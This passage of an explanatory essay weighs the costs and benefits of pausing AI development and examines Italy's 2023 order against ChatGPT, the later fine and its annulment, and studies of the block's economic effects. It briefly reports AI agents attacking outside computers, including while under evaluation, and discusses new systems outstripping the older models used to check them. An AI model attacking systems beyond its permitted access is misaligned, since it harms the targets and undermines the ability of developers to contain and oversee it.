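His answer depends on the value of a year of life, which he puts at about six times a year's consumption for the average American. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction $g$ but risks losing everything with probability $\delta$. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below $g/\delta$, which is 10 with his numbers. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value rises from six, and they should stop when it reaches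 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit declines faster, at a rate economists often assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, with incomes 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% annual risk, the limit is five. The value of a year of life today is already above that limit, so they should switch the AI off at once.

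By the same rule, today's Americans should accept an annual extinction risk of up to about 1.7% for 10% growth, but only 0.33% for 2% growth. But Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. This is also why he and Bostrom seem to disagree so much. People have little reason to risk their lives on AI if they expect it mainly to make them richer, and a good deal more if they expect it to cure ageing.

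Jones considers only running the AI or stopping it, not waiting to make it safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of waiting and includes the growth that would happen without AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code behind the results and found that a pause was the best choice under some settings.

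In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much people should pay to reduce the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of the country's output per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. He doesn't discuss spending the money on delay, but the same value of life applies. Suppose a delay cost each American a one-off $4,250 (5% of annual output per head) and cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The added safety would be worth $10,000 to each person, so the delay would be well worth the money unless it also led to many deaths.

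### The overhang

A pause could also make AI more dangerous afterward. Alexander explains that gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they face more powerful ones. If chips and methods keep improving while training is stopped, capabilities could jump when it resumes. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) considers this a reason not to pause at all. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what people intended) to sudden jumps in capability. After a small step, developers can use the previous, well-tested generation of AI to help check the new one, but after a large jump, the new system might be smarter than all of its checkers combined.

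A lot of progress can build up during a pause. If training stops for two years while methods improve sixfold a year, each chip can then do the work of $6 \times 6 = 36$. Researchers call this combination of chips and methods effective compute. Belrose expects hardware performance per dollar to keep doubling every 2.5 years, which would multiply effective compute for the same budget by another 1.7 over two years, or 16 over ten.

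A factor of 36 would raise capability only modestly, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, two years of better methods would add about 0.6 units, while the frontier normally rises by 0.55 units a year. The first models after the pause would therefore jump ahead by about 13 months of normal progress, so a two-year stop in training would delay AI and its benefits by about 11 months. If companies had also kept buying chips at the usual rate, they might make up the whole two years at once.

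This suggests one answer to the overhang argument. The jump brings AI at most to where it would have been without the delay, and people have had two more years to prepare for it. The change is still sudden, which is a real drawback but perhaps not a reason to prefer having the same capabilities earlier.

Methods would also probably improve more slowly during a pause, because some of the largest past gains depended on growing compute. Companies would have less reason to buy chips that they weren't allowed to use. But if a pause covered only training, people could still use today's models to search for better methods. The factor of 36 could therefore be too high or too low.

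The design of the pause matters more than the exact number. A government could let training resume with a limit of one thirty-sixth of the old size, so that the first new models would be about as capable as the last ones before the pause, and then raise the limit gradually. Belrose accepts that lifting a pause slowly would help, but doubts politicians would manage it carefully. She also expects the chips available for training to improve faster than they would have without a pause.

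Pacing avoids most of the problem because developers use new methods as they find them, only more slowly. A short pause also leaves little time for unused methods to accumulate. Six months of better methods multiply effective compute by about 2.4, which is equivalent to a little over three months of normal progress. A ban could also cover research into methods, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose, but enforcing that would be much more intrusive. The overhang is mainly an argument against long training halts that end all at once.

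### Studying models that don't exist yet

Belrose's other main objection is that safety researchers need better models to study. They make progress by testing a system, noticing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a pause would leave them with only the models they already have. She thinks the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 were something like a trial run for a pause. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory, little of which she considers useful today. The methods that made chatbots helpful and mostly harmless came later, from work on large language models.

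This objection was much stronger in 2023 than it is now, for the reason Amodei gives. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as it could be, so there was little left to learn from it. But the agents that attacked other companies' computers in 2026 are plainly not well aligned. Still, a ten-year pause would probably bring back some of the problems of the years before GPT-3.

Bostrom takes the same reasoning further and argues for pausing as late as possible, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, they will learn much faster by studying it. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, then at 25% for a year, and then slowly. About half of the risk is gone after 16 months. If such a system is five years away and the initial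 risk is 20%, the best pause before deploying it is around nine months. If people could also choose how quickly to get there, the best choice in the model would be to skip the five years entirely.

The conclusion depends on a burst of learning that he assumes in the model, and nobody knows whether it will happen. It also requires developers to contain a very dangerous system for months while they study it. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers while the company was evaluating them, so pausing at the testing stage isn't necessarily safe. Grace finds it plausible that a limited amount of delay is best saved for later, but also plausible that it isn't, and she knows of no analysis that settles the matter.

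### Who gets ahead

When only some developers slow down, the others catch up. Alexander notes that the companies most likely to obey a pause are those that care most about safety, so a poorly enforced pause would mainly hurt those companies. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause, or to work remotely for laboratories there. She also expects those countries to invest more in AI to get ahead while they can.

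A pause could easily do more harm than good. Suppose a one-year pause makes it 20 percentage points more likely that a less careful developer builds the first superintelligence, and that its system is 10 points more likely to cause a catastrophe than a more careful developer's. The pause then adds two points of risk. Safety work done during the pause would have to reduce risk by more than two points before it began to make up for the lives lost by waiting.

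Grace replies that a race doesn't always reward speed. In her simplest example, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so both should build. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, ten units each. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, so it is better to hold back if the other player does. But if the other player builds, a player who holds back loses ten units, while one who also builds loses six on average.

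At lower odds of disaster this becomes an ordinary arms race again. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is profitable whenever the chance of disaster is below 45%, far above the 5% or 10% that AI researchers typically estimate. But she stresses that the payoffs are made up, and losing everything is surely worse than ten times the cost of building. If each player would lose 1,000 units in a disaster, building alone is profitable only when the chance of disaster is below 0.9%. Whether racing to build AI is worthwhile depends on how bad the players think extinction would be, and they may well disagree.

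In a more detailed model, Grace finds that even a fairly low risk can favour caution. The model assumes that unaligned AI has a 7% chance of killing everyone and that the rival is racing as fast as possible. The best choice is still to put all one's effort into safety, because half of the benefit of that work spreads to the rival, and a safer rival is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. This requires the rival to adopt the safety work, which is more likely if the work is cheap and doesn't slow the rival down.

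A leading developer could also pause to make its system safer, then resume before anyone overtakes it. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But in his model, a lead of a few months is only about long enough for the first burst of safety work, not the slower year that follows.

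## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, two days after the open letter for a six-month pause became public, Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy, making Italy the first Western country to lose access, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023). The order was privacy enforcement and had nothing to do with the dangers that worried most of the letter's signatories, though many people took it for a first government pause on AI. The case still matters for judging pauses because one government acting alone got a leading AI company to withdraw its main product from a large market and then change it.

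### A leak and an urgent order

The case began with a software bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own on 20 March 2023. The bug also exposed details of people who paid for ChatGPT Plus, including their names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, included OpenAI's account of the leak in the decision that ended its investigation, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante privacy, 2024). OpenAI said it traced the fault to an open-source library, fixed it the same day and emailed everyone whose data the bug might have exposed, including 440 people in Italy. It reported the leak to the Irish data-protection authority on 23 March, because it was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland, and assumed that the Irish authority would inform those in other countries.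 The Garante learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry.

Ten days after the leak, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed urgent order no. 112 on his own. The authority's rules allow this when there is no time to convene its four-member board, but such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. The board ratified this one on 8 April.

The order, which is available in English as Garante privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), doesn't mention the leak. It gives four grounds:

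- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with that data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data and training its models on it.
- What ChatGPT wrote about people was not always accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

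Fixing the bug resolved none of these problems. The leak drew the authority's attention to ChatGPT, but all four objections already applied before it.

The order's grounds come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on information about identifiable people. The GDPR requires every use of such information to have a "legal basis" from a short list of justifications. For example, a company can rely on the person's consent, a contract with that person, or its own "legitimate interest" if this doesn't override the person's rights.

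In its press release, quoted in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the authority treated the missing legal basis as more important than the missing information. The lack of a legal basis was also the objection that could have disrupted AI development most. OpenAI later told the authority that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources, mostly on the web, and that it couldn't exclude all personal information in advance because its models needed some to learn how language works. If the authority had insisted on consent from everyone mentioned in that text, OpenAI could hardly have kept training in the same way without breaking the law.

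### OpenAI's decision to block Italy

Order no. 112 was a provisional limitation, a temporary restriction on processing personal data that national authorities can impose under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. It covered the data of everyone in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and offer any justification. If it disobeyed, it risked criminal penalties under Italian law and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

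*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) explains that OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy. The authority did not tell internet providers to block a website, or tell OpenAI to halt a training run or delete a model. In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, the jurist Azzollini (2023) argued that OpenAI could have kept the service running without the data that the order covered. She suspected that it hadn't done so because it could not separate one person's data from everyone else's. If so, it would also struggle to correct or erase someone's data on request, which the GDPR requires.

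Azzollini was right that the authority had not imposed the block, but its order left OpenAI little choice. People who sign up for ChatGPT give an email address and then type in whatever they like, so OpenAI could not serve people in Italy without processing their data. Scudiero (2023) wrote in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that the order in effect required ChatGPT to become inaccessible from Italy. The authority seems to have taken much the same view, since it said in a press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (Garante privacy, 2023), that the service would be available again from Italy once the authority lifted the limitation.

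The geoblock also complied only partly with the order. On a literal reading, the limitation protected people in Italy who had never opened ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web. Blocking Italian users stopped OpenAI from gathering new data from them, but a user in Paris could still ask about someone in Rome and get an answer based on data collected earlier. To prevent that, OpenAI might have had to filter every answer about people in Italy or shut ChatGPT down worldwide. In its next order, the authority did not object to this.

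### The nine conditions

OpenAI emailed the authority on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its senior managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April. In letters over the next two days, the company promised to cooperate and asked the authority to withdraw the limitation. The board answered on 11 April with order no. 114, published as Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions. The board would suspend the limitation once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

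| What the authority required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain on its website how it uses personal data for training, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | Published a privacy policy on training |
| 2. Let people in Italy object to the use of data about them obtained from others | Offered an objection and erasure form to people in Europe |
| 3. Let them correct false statements about themselves, or have their data erased if correction is impossible | Took requests by email or through the same form while it researched ways to correct errors |
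| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register, or when they first return | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
| 5. Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users object to training on their conversations | Provided an opt-out form |
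| 7. Ask users in Italy their age and turn away minors | Turned away those who gave an age under 13, and let in those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start using it by 30 September | Proposed several methods in May, then hired an outside company, Yoti |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the authority | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without the authority's agreement |

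OpenAI told the authority on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day after about four weeks offline. Users were asked to confirm their age on a screen headed "Welcome back, Italy", according to The Fix's *Why ChatGPT is back in Italy and what its return tells us*.

The authority got less than it had asked for. It had wanted to keep out everyone under 18 for the time being, but OpenAI admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed. The company also had no reliable way to correct false statements. In November 2023 it said that it corrected them where it could, for example with further training, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether. This partly supports Azzollini's suspicion, because information hidden from the output may remain in the model.

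Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported that the form for objecting to training was open to users throughout the European Union. But according to the Indian news site ThePrint, people had to supply detailed personal information and prompts showing that ChatGPT processed their data. OpenAI also made some of the new information available outside Europe, the authority said in a statement quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The later age checks, in which Yoti could estimate a user's age from a selfie or read it from an identity document, applied only to users in Italy.

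None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model, test one for dangerous abilities or delay the next one. Within two weeks, the authority had also greatly softened its objection to training on personal data, an objection that had threatened the way language models are trained. For data from users, OpenAI only had to name a different legal basis and offer a way to opt out, although the authority kept the right to examine the choice of legal basis later. For data from the web, OpenAI had to inform people and let them object.

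### Objections to the order

Some Italian lawyers asked why the matter was too urgent for a board meeting, given that ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months. The order lists the alleged violations but gives no reason why acting on them couldn't wait a few more days. Critics also wondered how OpenAI was supposed to find the data of people in Italy among billions of words from the web.

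Another complaint was that the authority was wrong to say OpenAI gave users no information, because the company did have a privacy policy. Azzollini replied that the policy left out essential points. The 2024 decision supports her, though it describes the problem more carefully than the president's urgent order, which overstated it. In March 2023 the policy existed only in English, and people could not easily read it before registering. It also contained no notice to non-users that OpenAI might have trained on their data.

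The complaint about false answers was more contentious, since search engines turn up false information too. Azzollini pointed out that people using a search engine can judge each source for themselves, while ChatGPT gives them a finished answer whose sources were lost in training. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish how accurate the GDPR requires a chatbot to be. The authority eventually fined OpenAI, but not for inaccuracy.

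The authority defended itself by saying that it did not want to hamper AI's development but that companies had to follow European privacy rules (Fortune, 2023). Azzollini made a stronger case for it, arguing that a public authority can't treat applying the law as optional and should protect people's rights first and talk to the company afterwards. The order did bring OpenAI into talks quickly. But a formal warning with a deadline, which the authority didn't try, might have produced the same changes without cutting off a whole country.

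### Why people took it for a pause

The timing encouraged people to connect the order with the open letter. Scudiero wrote on 1 April that Stanzione had in effect adopted the moratorium that Elon Musk and others had just requested. The news site Blitz Quotidiano began its report by noting that the order came just as many experts were raising the alarm about AI.

The letter called for a pause in training and would have left ChatGPT online. The Italian authority instead acted against ChatGPT itself, and OpenAI could still train any model it wanted as long as it respected people's data.

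The authority's record also suggests that the order was part of its usual work. Scudiero compares it with an order against the video app TikTok in early 2021, which the authority lifted after the company promised better age checks. The authority had also issued an urgent order about the chatbot Replika on 2 February 2023 (Orlando and Imbruglia, 2023, in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*), seven weeks before the date on the open letter. It used its powers again in 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

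The Italian case is a good test of whether one country can make a foreign company withdraw an AI service and change it. OpenAI had no office in Italy, yet it complied almost at once and changed its product within a month. But the case can't show whether a government could halt training, or whether rivals would overtake a company that stopped, because the order didn't prevent OpenAI from working on its next model. Researchers have separately tried to measure how much the block affected people in Italy.

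### The €15 million fine

OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union in March 2023, only a representative. Scudiero pointed out that any of the 27 national authorities could therefore act as Italy had, without coordinating with the others. He hoped they wouldn't act alone, since the problem crossed borders and needed a common answer. On 13 April the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, announced a task force on ChatGPT. Orlando and Imbruglia describe this as a consequence of the Italian order.

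The Italian investigation continued long after ChatGPT's return. The authority sent OpenAI its formal charges on 26 January 2024, heard the company in April and adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November. On 20 December it announced that OpenAI had to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

The decision lists five kinds of violation. OpenAI had not reported the leak to the Italian authority, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training, and had not informed people properly. It also had no system for checking ages, and it had not carried out the 2023 information campaign as ordered.

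OpenAI had contested all of this. It argued that the GDPR did not apply to its training before 30 November 2022, because until then it offered nothing to people in Europe. It said it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to be a major consumer product. It also produced a draft assessment, dated 24 February 2023, that named legitimate interest as its legal basis. The authority replied that the assessment came too late, since a company must choose its legal basis before it starts using the data.

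OpenAI asked the Court of Rome to annul the decision. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. Filing the case had already automatically suspended the information campaign.

### Why the court annulled it

On 18 March 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the wrong country's authority had made it. The GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule applies when a company established in the European Union processes data across several member states. The authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead. Other authorities can contribute, but the company normally answers to the lead authority alone. For OpenAI that is the Irish authority, which formally recognised the company's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after Italy's authority had sent its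 charges and almost nine months before Italy's authority imposed the fine.

The GDPR doesn't specify what happens to a case already under way when a company acquires its first European establishment. The court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which says that the authority handling such a case must pass it to the new lead authority unless it has already made a final decision. The court held that Italy had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have handed it to Ireland the following month.

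The Italian authority argued that this applied only to continuing violations. It had sent Ireland the files on those and kept the files on violations that OpenAI had completed before February 2024. It cited a passage in the opinion about questions that "mainly" concern continuing violations. The judge, Damiana Colla, answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". Continuing violations simply come up more often, because a company is more likely to move or open an office during a long violation than a short one.

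She also saw a practical problem with the authority's distinction. A court would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew which authority could investigate, and two countries could each handle part of the same case. The date of the final decision is much easier to establish than the kind of violation.

The authority's last argument was that the law in force at the time of a violation should govern it. The judge replied that OpenAI's new establishment in Ireland was a change in the facts, not in the law. She noted that other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to the Irish authority.

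This reasoning seems sound if the 2019 opinion is right, but it lets a company launch a product throughout Europe, open an office in the country of its choice once investigations begin, and move every unfinished case there. Companies therefore benefit when their investigations take a long time. There is no sign that OpenAI deliberately took advantage of this, since it was setting up the subsidiary before the leak and registered it on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order.

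OpenAI had raised ten objections to the fine, and the court upheld the first without deciding the other nine. It therefore did not rule on whether the company had trained its models lawfully, whether it should have reported the leak to Italy, whether the law required age checks, or whether €15 million was too much. Order no. 112 was not before the court. The judge made each side pay its own costs because the legal questions were new. It is unclear whether the authority has challenged the judgment.

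A single country would now find it harder to fine OpenAI, as Italy tried to do, but it could perhaps still restrict ChatGPT temporarily. The judgment mentions an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR that lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures, even when another country's authority has the lead. These measures apply only in the acting authority's own country and can last at most three months, about three times as long as ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy.

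## What the Italian block changed

Italy's block gave economists something close to an experiment. At the end of March 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT overnight, for reasons unrelated to how they worked, while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Several teams have since compared the two groups to find out what losses the block caused and how well it kept people from using ChatGPT.

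### How to measure a block

The main method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose programmers in Italy finish 10 tasks a day before the block and 5 during it, while programmers elsewhere finish 10 throughout. The estimated effect is the change in Italy minus the change elsewhere:

$$(5-10)-(10-10)=-5.$$

If output elsewhere had fallen from 10 to 8, perhaps because of a holiday, the estimate would be −3, since Italy would probably have lost two tasks anyway.

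Comparing Italy with other countries assumes that Italy would have followed the same path without the block. Nobody can check that directly, so researchers look at whether the countries followed similar trends before the block. Easter makes the assumption riskier here, because Good Friday fell on 7 April, a week after the block began, and people in different countries don't all take the same days off.

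### One study, two answers

The first attempt to measure the block's effects appeared three weeks after the order. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected hourly records of more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* presented this as evidence that programmers' productivity had come to depend on ChatGPT.

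The 50% figure is the estimated fall in the daily chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published a release. A release is a finished version of a program for others to install, so this is a much narrower measure than output. On a typical day about 2.4% of these users published one, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The Italian group contained roughly 960 such users, so the result amounts to about 12 fewer people a day publishing a release. The margin of error is very wide, from a fall of about a tenth to a fall of about nine-tenths.

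Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried three broader measures of activity, and none changed significantly. Nothing changed significantly among users without a listed organisation either. Only one of the eight tests gave a clear result. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

The economists then redid the study with more data and replaced the first version. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used daily records of 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April. They also split users by experience, counting anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced. This time they corrected for the number of tests:

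| Group | What they measured | Daily average | Change during the block (percentage points) | Probability of a result this large by luck, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Produced any output | 23.1% | +0.6 | 0.96 |
| Less experienced | Produced any output | 23.4% | +1.9 | 0.18 |
| Less experienced | Share of proposed changes that project owners accepted | 2.6% | +1.2 | Below 0.001 |
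| Experienced | Closed an issue (a reported bug or request) | 2.0% | −0.8 | 0.11 |

Less experienced programmers seemed to do slightly more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones closed fewer issues. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the early 2023 version of ChatGPT often gave beginners code with errors they could not recognise, though they admit that it may instead have distracted the beginners.

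Only the rise in accepted changes clearly survives the correction, and there are reasons to doubt that too. The average is so low because most users have no proposals decided on a given day, and those days count as zero. A rise can therefore mean more proposals instead of better ones, and a second version of the measure showed no significant change. The economists also ran a check as if the block had begun a week early, and found that acceptance among less experienced Italians had fallen by 0.6 points in the last week of March compared with other countries. The real comparison uses that same week as its starting point, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

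The second version reports no equivalent of the 50% fall, and it counts releases only as part of a broader measure of output. In 2023 the economists blamed the fall on the time programmers spent getting round the block, but in 2024 they put more weight on the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Both versions give the same evidence that people looked for ways round the block, and both find no significant change in overall activity. There is also some evidence that the block disrupted experienced programmers. When Kreitmeir and Raschky compared people working on the same projects, they found that experienced Italians became about a fifth less likely to produce output on a given day.

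### Four months of code

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. It matched the Italians with similar users in the other two countries and counted how often each person started a project, saved a change to some code or proposed a change to a project. By this measure, Italian output fell by 6.4% during the block. That was about 0.4 fewer actions a week for the average Italian user, who did about six.

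The weekly results are less consistent. Compared with the last week before the block, output was 8% lower in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The fourth week included Italy's Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday. The researchers adjusted for public holidays, but not for people who also took the Monday off. Relative to the others, Italians had been about 5% more active in the first four weeks of the sample than in the four weeks just before the block. Averaging the weekly estimates and using only the four weeks before the block as the baseline gives a fall of about 4%.

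Most of the fall came from beginners. Output dropped by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and seems not to have recovered fully in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change. This is almost the opposite of the 2024 result, in which beginners did better without ChatGPT.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the first week of the block alone, they found an even larger overall fall, of 8.7%, over almost the same days that Kreitmeir and Raschky had studied. The teams' different ways of counting may explain the disagreement. A simple total gives a lot of weight to a few very active people, while the 2024 study mostly measured whether someone had done anything that day. The teams also chose different comparison countries and defined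 beginners differently. Neither result about beginners deserves much confidence until someone runs both methods on the same data.

The later study also covers learning and cooperation. During the block, Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages than expected, although the evidence is weak. Their code reviews, problem reports and discussions did not change significantly. After ChatGPT came back, these three activities rose to 9.6% above their level before the block, which Bonabi and colleagues present as a benefit of access to ChatGPT. But Italians had access in both periods, so something else must have changed between February and May, or people were catching up on work they had put off.

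For programmers as a whole, the loss was between nothing and several percent. This estimate covers only public projects and people who state their location, and it measures activity rather than the value of the software. Losing ChatGPT may have affected translators or students much more or much less than programmers.

### Share prices and analysts

Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained in early April that many companies were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines whether investors shared this worry. It pairs 228 listed Italian companies with 228 companies of similar size and profits in the same industries elsewhere in the European Union or in Britain. It then compares industries whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up, such as information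 and professional services, with less exposed ones.

By one estimate, the block reduced the value of exposed Italian companies by about 9%. During the four weeks of the block, exposed companies did about 4% worse than the rest in Italy and 4.7% better than the rest elsewhere in Europe. The estimate is the gap between these two figures, 8.7 percentage points, so more than half of it comes from exposed companies doing well outside Italy.

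A 9% loss is surprisingly large for four weeks without ChatGPT. If a company is worth 15 years of its current profits, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.6%, and few companies can have lost nearly that much. A 9% loss would make more sense if investors feared a much longer block or a series of similar restrictions. That is possible, since nobody knew when ChatGPT would return, but then the shares should have recovered once it did. Bertomeu and colleagues saw no notable recovery in the following two months. They suggest that the order had damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. The shares may instead have fallen for some other reason, particularly as the estimate gives larger companies more weight, so bad news at a few of them could have had a large effect.

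The researchers tested some alternative explanations. Exposed Italian companies had not fallen behind in August 2022, when the credit-rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's government debt, so they don't seem to suffer more from bad news about the country in general. Smaller and younger companies lost about 7% relative to others during the block, which fits the idea that a cheap tool helps them compete with established firms.

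The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. Olin Business School's press release about the research, *A cautionary tale* (2023), nevertheless said in its headline that the ban had hurt the economy. The share-price results support only the claim that some companies did worse than others. Established companies may even have gained if the block held back their smaller rivals.

The stronger part of this research compares financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same Italian companies. Bad news about a company should affect both groups' forecasts. During the block, the chance that analysts in Italy published a forecast in a given month fell by about 11 percentage points compared with the foreign group. A later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also reports that forecasts became less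 accurate and that tools for detecting AI-written text showed less use of AI by analysts in Italy. Its abstract focuses on analysts and on how efficiently investors used information, and does not mention the fall in share prices.

### How many people got round it

Users could get around OpenAI's geoblock with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, or with Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

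To estimate how much the block increased interest in VPNs, Kreitmeir and Raschky combined data from other EU countries into a synthetic control, an artificial Italy that closely followed the real one before the block. They measured how far the two diverged afterwards. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher in Italy than in the synthetic control. The difference shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so these figures don't show how many people looked for a VPN.

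Tor use changed less. The number of people connecting through its public entry points stayed almost the same, while the number using its unlisted ones, which are harder for websites and networks to recognise, rose by about 9%. Few people use Tor, so the extra users can't have been more than a small part of ChatGPT's Italian audience.

The economists think searches fell because people quickly found what they needed. People could also have given up, or lost interest as the story left the news. Companies that sell VPNs reported surging Italian demand at the time, but they profit when VPNs seem popular, and outsiders can't check their figures.

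People probably complied with the block more at work than at home. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, and a listed company has more to lose from breaking the rules than a freelance programmer. This may be why analysts in Italy published noticeably less, while the effect on programmers was small and uncertain.

If some Italians kept using ChatGPT despite the block, the studies measured smaller effects than a complete loss of access would have had. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking only at the first week, assuming few people would have set up a VPN by then. But searches for VPNs jumped that week, so it may have been one of the worst weeks to choose.

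Some people did not need to get round the block because they had a substitute. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that OpenAI helped to build, still worked in Italy, as did Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Google's chatbot Bard was not an option because it did not reach the European Union until July. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They do not see this as a sign of widespread switching, and the difference could easily be chance.

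### What the four weeks achieved

OpenAI's block probably stopped most use of ChatGPT in Italy, though the evidence is indirect because none of these researchers could see who was using it. The best evidence is the fall in AI-written text among Italian analysts, whose work gave them a reason to look for a way around the block. A determined minority clearly did find one. The block may still have been effective enough for the privacy regulator, which wanted OpenAI to change its practices, because losing most of a national market is a strong incentive even if some customers keep their access.

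Nothing suggests that the block delayed frontier AI. The order did not restrict OpenAI's training, and losing Italian customers would not have slowed the company much. Italy accounts for about 2% of world economic output. If it supplied a similar share of OpenAI's revenue, losing four weeks of Italian sales cost the company less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

OpenAI used the block to improve privacy, though not AI safety. In four weeks, it made changes that it had not made in the four months since ChatGPT's launch. The order also prompted other regulators to act. Bertomeu and colleagues list investigations announced in France on 11 April, Spain on 13 April and Germany on 24 April.

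### A longer or wider block

A longer block could have done more or less harm per week than this one. People might have settled on substitutes, and companies could have moved some work abroad. VPN use might have spread until the block had little effect, or OpenAI might have begun to look for it. But some harms build up slowly. If programmers learn fewer new languages without ChatGPT, the effect on their work would show up over years. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the block began, and few businesses had yet reorganised their work around it. A four-week block would be much more disruptive for a company that has.

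Widening the block would also change the results. All these studies compare Italy with places that still had ChatGPT, so they can't separate the harm of losing a tool from the harm of losing it while competitors keep it. If an Italian software company falls behind a French one because only the Italian company lost access, blocking both would remove that disadvantage. A block across the European Union would remove it among companies there, but they would still be at a disadvantage to American ones. Under a worldwide block, no company would fall behind in this way, but all of them might produce less, and economists would have no unaffected country to use for comparison.

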